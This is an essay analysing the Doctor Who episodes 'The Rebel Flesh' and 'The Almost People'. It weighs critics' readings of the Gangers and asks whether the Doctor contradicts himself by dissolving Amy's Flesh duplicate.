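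Bow fills the gap by appealing to Jennifer's personality. He first thought that she was too weak to resist the resentment of the Flesh itself, but a friend persuaded him that the resentment was her own. On this reading, Jennifer has always been timid and her colleagues look down on her. Her Ganger is a perfect copy of everything she kept hidden, in a body that can do real damage. This explains why the other Gangers don't become monsters. However, the original Jennifer shows little sign of such anger, and Bow's account gives the decommissionings almost no role. The BBC's episode page for *The Almost People* gives them more weight, describing a Ganger "driven mad" by her memories and a monster of the workers' "own making". The two explanations are compatible, but the factory is responsible only under the second.

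### Frightening Gangers

Hills mainly criticises the first episode for working against itself. He argues that the dialogue makes Cleaves the only monster, because she sees the Gangers as monsters, "whilst visuals constantly scream the very opposite" with the Gangers' blobby faces and twisting necks. He published this two days after the first episode and five days before the second, so he hadn't yet seen Jennifer's Ganger become an actual monster. He expected the Doctor's Ganger to calm the fear of doubles, and that part of the story goes roughly as he hoped.

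Matthew Graham wanted the Gangers to be both frightening and sympathetic. He told Den of Geek that he had asked for monsters, and described the cast as "sometimes monsters, sometimes like us". He told SFX that Steven Moffat had instructed him to scare the audience. But Graham also meant the Gangers to be humans who deserved rights, and he didn't want all of them to turn evil. Frightening the viewers can serve that purpose, because they then share the crew's reaction before the story gives them reason to distrust it. The eyes are the best example. Graham warned SFX's readers that the second episode was full of staring eyes and not for anyone who disliked them. In the story, the eyes are what remains of a Ganger as it dies, so the image is horrible partly because somebody is suffering.

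*Doctor Who 6-06* (2013), a post on the blog Episodist, describes an early scene in the second episode where only Jennifer's Ganger has a half-formed face, while the Gangers who dislike her revolutionary talk all look fully human. In the first episode, moderates and militants alike had half-formed faces at times. The later scene links a human face to moderate opinions, which is worse than the contradiction Hills complained about.

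Reviewers mostly disliked her final transformation. Doux Reviews thought the effects were poor and the monster was an excuse for "random action" in an episode that already had enough going on. Dan Martin in The Guardian complained that a dark, thoughtful story went back to camp running through corridors, and Gavin Fuller in The Daily Telegraph called it "something of a pity". Dais Johnston, however, found the monster effective in *15 Years Ago, Doctor Who Perfected A Classic Sci-Fi Trope*. Johnston admired that the Doctor affirms the Gangers' humanity instead of defeating them.

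Episodist objects to the story on political grounds. The only character who turns into a giant monster is the Ganger who wants to free the Gangers used as slave labour in India. The story portrays the man who wants to see his family as moral and the woman who wants political change as a megalomaniac.

The transformation does little harm to the case for the Gangers in general. Three of the four crew Gangers still alive by the second episode choose peace after Adam's call, and Cleaves's Ganger dies protecting humans. They are made of the same Flesh as Jennifer's Ganger, so the Flesh can't be what makes her a killer. The transformation also adds little to the case against her revolt, which already rested on the murder of her original and the trap in the acid room. But it makes her complaint about working conditions easy to forget, because people being chased down a tunnel by a creature don't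 stop to consider whether its complaint is fair.

The Doctor sends Cleaves and Dicken's Ganger to tell the public about the Flesh. Episodist thinks it naive to expect much from this, because people know roughly how their cheap clothes are made and buy them anyway. Choosing publicity over revolution is also much easier when a time machine can carry the speakers to a press conference. One of those speakers is the original Cleaves, who killed the first Ganger and ordered the rest incinerated. She gets a cure for her blood clot and a chance to make amends, while nobody offers Jennifer's Ganger either.

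## Whether the Doctor contradicts himself by dissolving Amy's Ganger

Cleaves and Dicken's Ganger have just left to speak publicly for the Gangers when Amy doubles over in pain. The Doctor and Rory get her back to the TARDIS, whose engines had permanently stabilised the Gangers of Jimmy and Dicken minutes earlier. The Doctor tells her that she is in labour and orders Rory to step away from her, which Tardis Wiki says he does reluctantly. The Doctor explains that he went to the factory to see the Flesh in its early stages because he needed to learn how to stop the signal connecting Amy to the body in front of him.

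Amy says she is scared. The Doctor promises that they will find her wherever she is, then switches on the sonic screwdriver, and she collapses into a puddle of Flesh. The original Amy wakes in a medical capsule, heavily pregnant and wearing a white hospital gown. A panel slides open above her, and a woman with an eyepatch tells her to push.

The first episode sets this up. In the transcript at TARDIS Guide, the ship's scanner can't determine whether Amy is pregnant, and the Doctor tries to drop her and Rory off for fish and chips so he can go on alone. At the factory he talks of "early Flesh", as if he had met a later kind, and Jimmy asks why he is really there. While Amy is looking for Rory, she sees the woman with the eyepatch, who is her captor, watching her through a hatch in a wall. Amy is seeing her through the link. Beth Willis, an executive producer, said that the Ganger had stood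 in for Amy since the beginning of the series.

### Ryan Britt's objection

Ryan Britt argues in Reactor's *The Almost Plot* (2011) that the story contradicts its own premise twice. For most of two episodes, the Doctor insists that the Gangers are as real and important as their originals. He changes places with his own Ganger to prove it, and Amy feels guilty for treating the Ganger as a nonentity. Then he finds Amy's Ganger on his own ship and destroys her "brutally and quickly". Britt says nobody would expect the Doctor to blow human beings apart with his screwdriver, so seeing Amy's Ganger splatter undoes whatever the story had established about the Gangers' worth.

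Britt concedes that Amy's Ganger was not "fully animated" like the others. But he thinks the story explains the Gangers' awakening too vaguely for viewers to see the difference, and he asks whether the TARDIS's energy might have turned her into a second Amy. It partly answers him that Amy's Ganger had lived in the TARDIS for the whole series and was aboard when it stabilised the other two, yet she still needed a signal. Even if the ship could have woken her eventually, the Doctor would have prevented a second Amy from coming into existence, which is different from killing one.

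The other betrayal concerns the workers. Britt finds their situation preposterous, with an island, a castle that is hard to move around in, and acid everywhere. Half of them seem to be there only to die, so that the numbers of humans and Gangers end up equal. He concludes that they serve to set up the revelation about Amy, and that "the real miners are no more real than the gangers". This is mostly wrong about how the script was written, since Graham had finished the workers' story before Moffat told him what the last scene had to contain. It may still describe the last scene's effect on the audience, who stop thinking about Jimmy and Adam as soon as Amy starts to melt.

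Britt ends by asking how he can care about anyone in a universe where anyone might be a Ganger. This is an odd question after his complaint that the Doctor doesn't take Gangers seriously enough. If Gangers matter as much as their originals, a viewer who learns that a favourite character is one has no reason to care less. The Unaffiliated Critic draws the opposite conclusion from the same scene, that Amy had been there all season because the heart and soul count and "not the container".

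In *'Doctor Who' conundrum*, a FlickFilosopher essay from the days after the broadcast, MaryAnn Johanson goes further than Britt. She can't see how the Doctor "does not commit murder". He had felt the Flesh's pain, and she sees no urgent reason to destroy Amy's Ganger at that moment. She considers whether he is punishing Amy for her prejudice against his Ganger, but decides that this would be out of character. Her best explanation is that the surviving Doctor is secretly a more advanced Ganger who looks down on early Flesh. She calls this idea disturbing, and nothing in the episode supports it.

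### One mind or two

Most of the Doctor's defenders answer that Amy's Ganger was still linked to her, so the only mind involved was Amy's, which survived. According to Tardis Wiki's *Doctor Who television discontinuity and plot holes/The Almost People*, he only interrupted her signal. Without the signal, the Ganger lost its form and became plain Flesh again, which is still alive but no longer a copy of anybody.

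A commenter at Doux Reviews thought that whether the Doctor contradicts himself depends entirely on who keeps the Ganger's memories, Amy or the Flesh. The joke that opens the first episode suggests that Amy does. Buzzer comes down the corridor arguing about whether Jennifer pushed him, so he remembers the accident that destroyed his Ganger. An operator evidently keeps the memories of a linked Ganger right up to its destruction. By the same mechanism, Amy should wake in the capsule remembering her travels in the TARDIS, having lost only the Ganger's body.

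An independent Ganger's death is different. If Jimmy's Ganger had dissolved just after Adam's call, everything he had felt since the storm would have been lost, because the original Jimmy was elsewhere and felt other things. On Parfit's view of survival, Amy keeps everything that matters when her Ganger dissolves, while Jimmy's Ganger would have kept only what he and Jimmy already shared.

The reply also has some weak support from outside the episode. TV Tropes' *Doctor Who S32 E6 "The Almost People"* lists it under "Word of God", the site's label for statements by a work's makers. The page says that Amy's Ganger was confirmed to be "just a flesh suit" for her broadcast consciousness, and that a sentient Ganger wouldn't have dissolved when disconnected, but it doesn't say who confirmed this or where. A commenter at Doux Reviews is "having some difficulty with Matthew Graham's explanation",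 so Graham probably did say something on the subject, but the comment that quoted him is gone. His interviews with Den of Geek and SFX were published before the broadcast and don't reveal the twist.

The claim about disconnection fits what Cleaves says in the first episode, that Gangers return to pure Flesh when the link shuts down. After the storm, her crew's Gangers kept their form because they no longer needed a link. The collapse of Amy's Ganger therefore looks like proof that she had no mind of her own. But the Doctor used the sonic screwdriver, which had just dissolved three independent Gangers, including his own, and the result looked much the same. Only his explanation indicates that he was blocking a signal this time.

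One reader of FlickFilosopher found a better clue on a third viewing. When the Doctor's Ganger says goodbye to Amy, he tells her to push, "but only when she tells you to". So he knew what she was, and he didn't ask the Doctor to spare her. The reader concludes that both Doctors confirm she was only an avatar. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the Doctor's Ganger didn't have the Doctor's mind and wasn't just as anxious to get Amy back.

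### Whether linked Flesh feels anything

Even if there was no second Amy, the Flesh itself might have felt something. Johanson points out that when the Doctor puts his hand in the vat, no human is operating the Flesh he touches. The main storm hasn't arrived yet. The Flesh seems to scan him and then pulls his hand to its surface, and he says he felt it in his mind: "I reached out to it, and it to me." He calls it "so alive". This is good evidence that Flesh can respond to a mind before any storm has changed it. It is weaker evidence of suffering, and the Doctor may partly have felt the workers, since he immediately accuses them of piling their personalities into the vat.

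In the opening scene, according to the TARDIS Guide transcript, Buzzer has been chatting in the corridor for some time before his old body finishes dissolving in the acid. During that time, the body still has his face but his mind is no longer in it, so if it feels anything, he isn't the one feeling it.

If the nerve endings cut off like an airbag, as Jennifer says, that would explain why Buzzer stays good-humoured while his legs melt and waves cheerfully as the others leave. But an airbag protects only the driver, and Jennifer is describing only what the worker feels. Nobody at the factory has had any reason to find out what happens in the Flesh after the worker has gone.

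Her Ganger later claims to know, because she remembers her earlier deaths, which happened while her original was still operating her. But the Flesh may only have recorded those deaths, and she may have first felt the horror after the storm, as someone might be appalled by a film of their own surgery. The heap of discarded Gangers is open to similar doubt, because Rory sees it only after the storm. The review *Series 6, Episode 6* takes the heap to mean that all Gangers had the potential for sentience, and calls the destruction of Amy's Ganger "a bit damn callous".

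The Doctor tells the crew that the storm has "hardwired" the Gangers and that they are becoming people, which implies that they weren't people before. Just before this, he says that the Flesh was never merely moss. He seems to believe that the Flesh is always alive and perhaps always a little aware, but that a Ganger becomes a person only when its mind can run without an operator. Dissolving Amy's Ganger is consistent with that view. He never explains it, though, and Mark Watches leaves open whether he broke his own moral code or Amy's Ganger was a different type of being.

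Amy's Ganger may well have been different from the factory's Gangers, since Amy's captors used a later form of the technology. The later Flesh might feel either less or more than the factory's.

### What he would have to answer for

If linked Flesh feels nothing, the Doctor has destroyed a piece of equipment, and any complaint has to be about how he treated Amy. She tells him she is scared, and he wakes her without asking, alone, in labour and held by her kidnappers. Johanson thinks it might have been kinder not to tell her, and suggests that Amy could have helped to rescue herself through the Ganger. But a woman who is about to give birth has some right to know it. A Tardis Wiki contributor says the Ganger was a spy, which would be a good reason to keep her out of any rescue, but the episode doesn't establish that her captors could listen in. Commenters at Doux Reviews disagree about whether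 cutting the link would help the Doctor find Amy, and he doesn't explain how it would.

This supposition also weakens the case against the factory. If only a freak storm can make a Ganger feel, the thousands of ordinary deaths in acid hurt nobody, and *Series 6, Episode 6* reasonably asks why the Doctor urges the survivors to argue for Gangers' rights in general. The best answer is that an ordinary electric shock was apparently enough to make a Ganger feel on the Isle of Sheppey. An industry whose equipment can become a person at any moment needs rules, even if the equipment feels nothing until then.

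If linked Flesh does feel something, the Doctor caused pain, and he knew it. This still wouldn't be murder, because the Flesh would have suffered, not another Amy. It would be closer to hurting an animal to free a kidnapped woman. Many people would accept that but expect some regret, so Johanson's question about why the Doctor is so cavalier is a fair one. The only sign that he has considered the pain is his promise to be as humane as possible, which a commenter at Doux Reviews recalls. At FlickFilosopher, a reader who is sure that Amy's Ganger had no mind of her own still wanted the Doctor to hesitate, and would have moved the scene to the following episode to separate it from his defence of the Gangers.

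### The twist and the story around it

Critics admired the ending, but several thought it overshadowed the rest of the episode. GamesRadar's *Doctor Who "The Almost People"* predicted that people would remember the episode above all for its final revelation. Neela Debnath in The Independent praised the cliffhanger but wrote that it "eclipsed" the episode, and Matt Risely at IGN thought it detracted from the whole. Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Series 6 Episodes 5/6* said that an almost old-fashioned story about a base under siege became "something quite radically different" in five minutes. *Series 6, Episode 6* said that reviewing it was more like reviewing two episodes, though its reviewer had found the plot predictable and welcomed the change.

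In the Den of Geek interview, Graham criticises the American remake of *Life on Mars* for an ending that nobody could have imagined. He says anyone can do that, and gives the example "Guess what? Amy's a cyberman" (Cybermen are among the programme's oldest robotic villains). That twist would work only because it was "irrational and stupid". Graham already knew that his own script ended with Amy turning out to be a Ganger. By the standard he applies to *Life on Mars*, that ending is fair, because the clues had been accumulating for weeks and his two episodes had explained what a Ganger was.

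In a 2026 retrospective, Dais Johnston says the episode's "genius" is that it tells a layered story about being human while advancing the series' larger plot, and ties that plot to its own premise. Johnston also credits the Doctor with affirming the Gangers' humanity and giving them a happy ending, and sees no conflict between this and his dissolving Amy's Ganger. The happy ending is smaller than Johnston suggests, since only two Gangers survive. But Johnston is right about the link between plot and premise, because without the factory, viewers would have had no idea what was happening to Amy and no reason to feel uneasy about it.

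Moffat used the Flesh again a week later in "A Good Man Goes to War", which he wrote himself. The Doctor and Rory gather an army and storm the asteroid base where Madame Kovarian, the woman with the eyepatch, is holding Amy. They recover Amy and her newborn daughter, Melody. Then Kovarian sends a signal, and the baby dissolves in Amy's arms. The baby was also made of Flesh, and Kovarian still has the real child. Amy and the others grieve for the stolen Melody, but nobody asks whether the Flesh baby felt anything.
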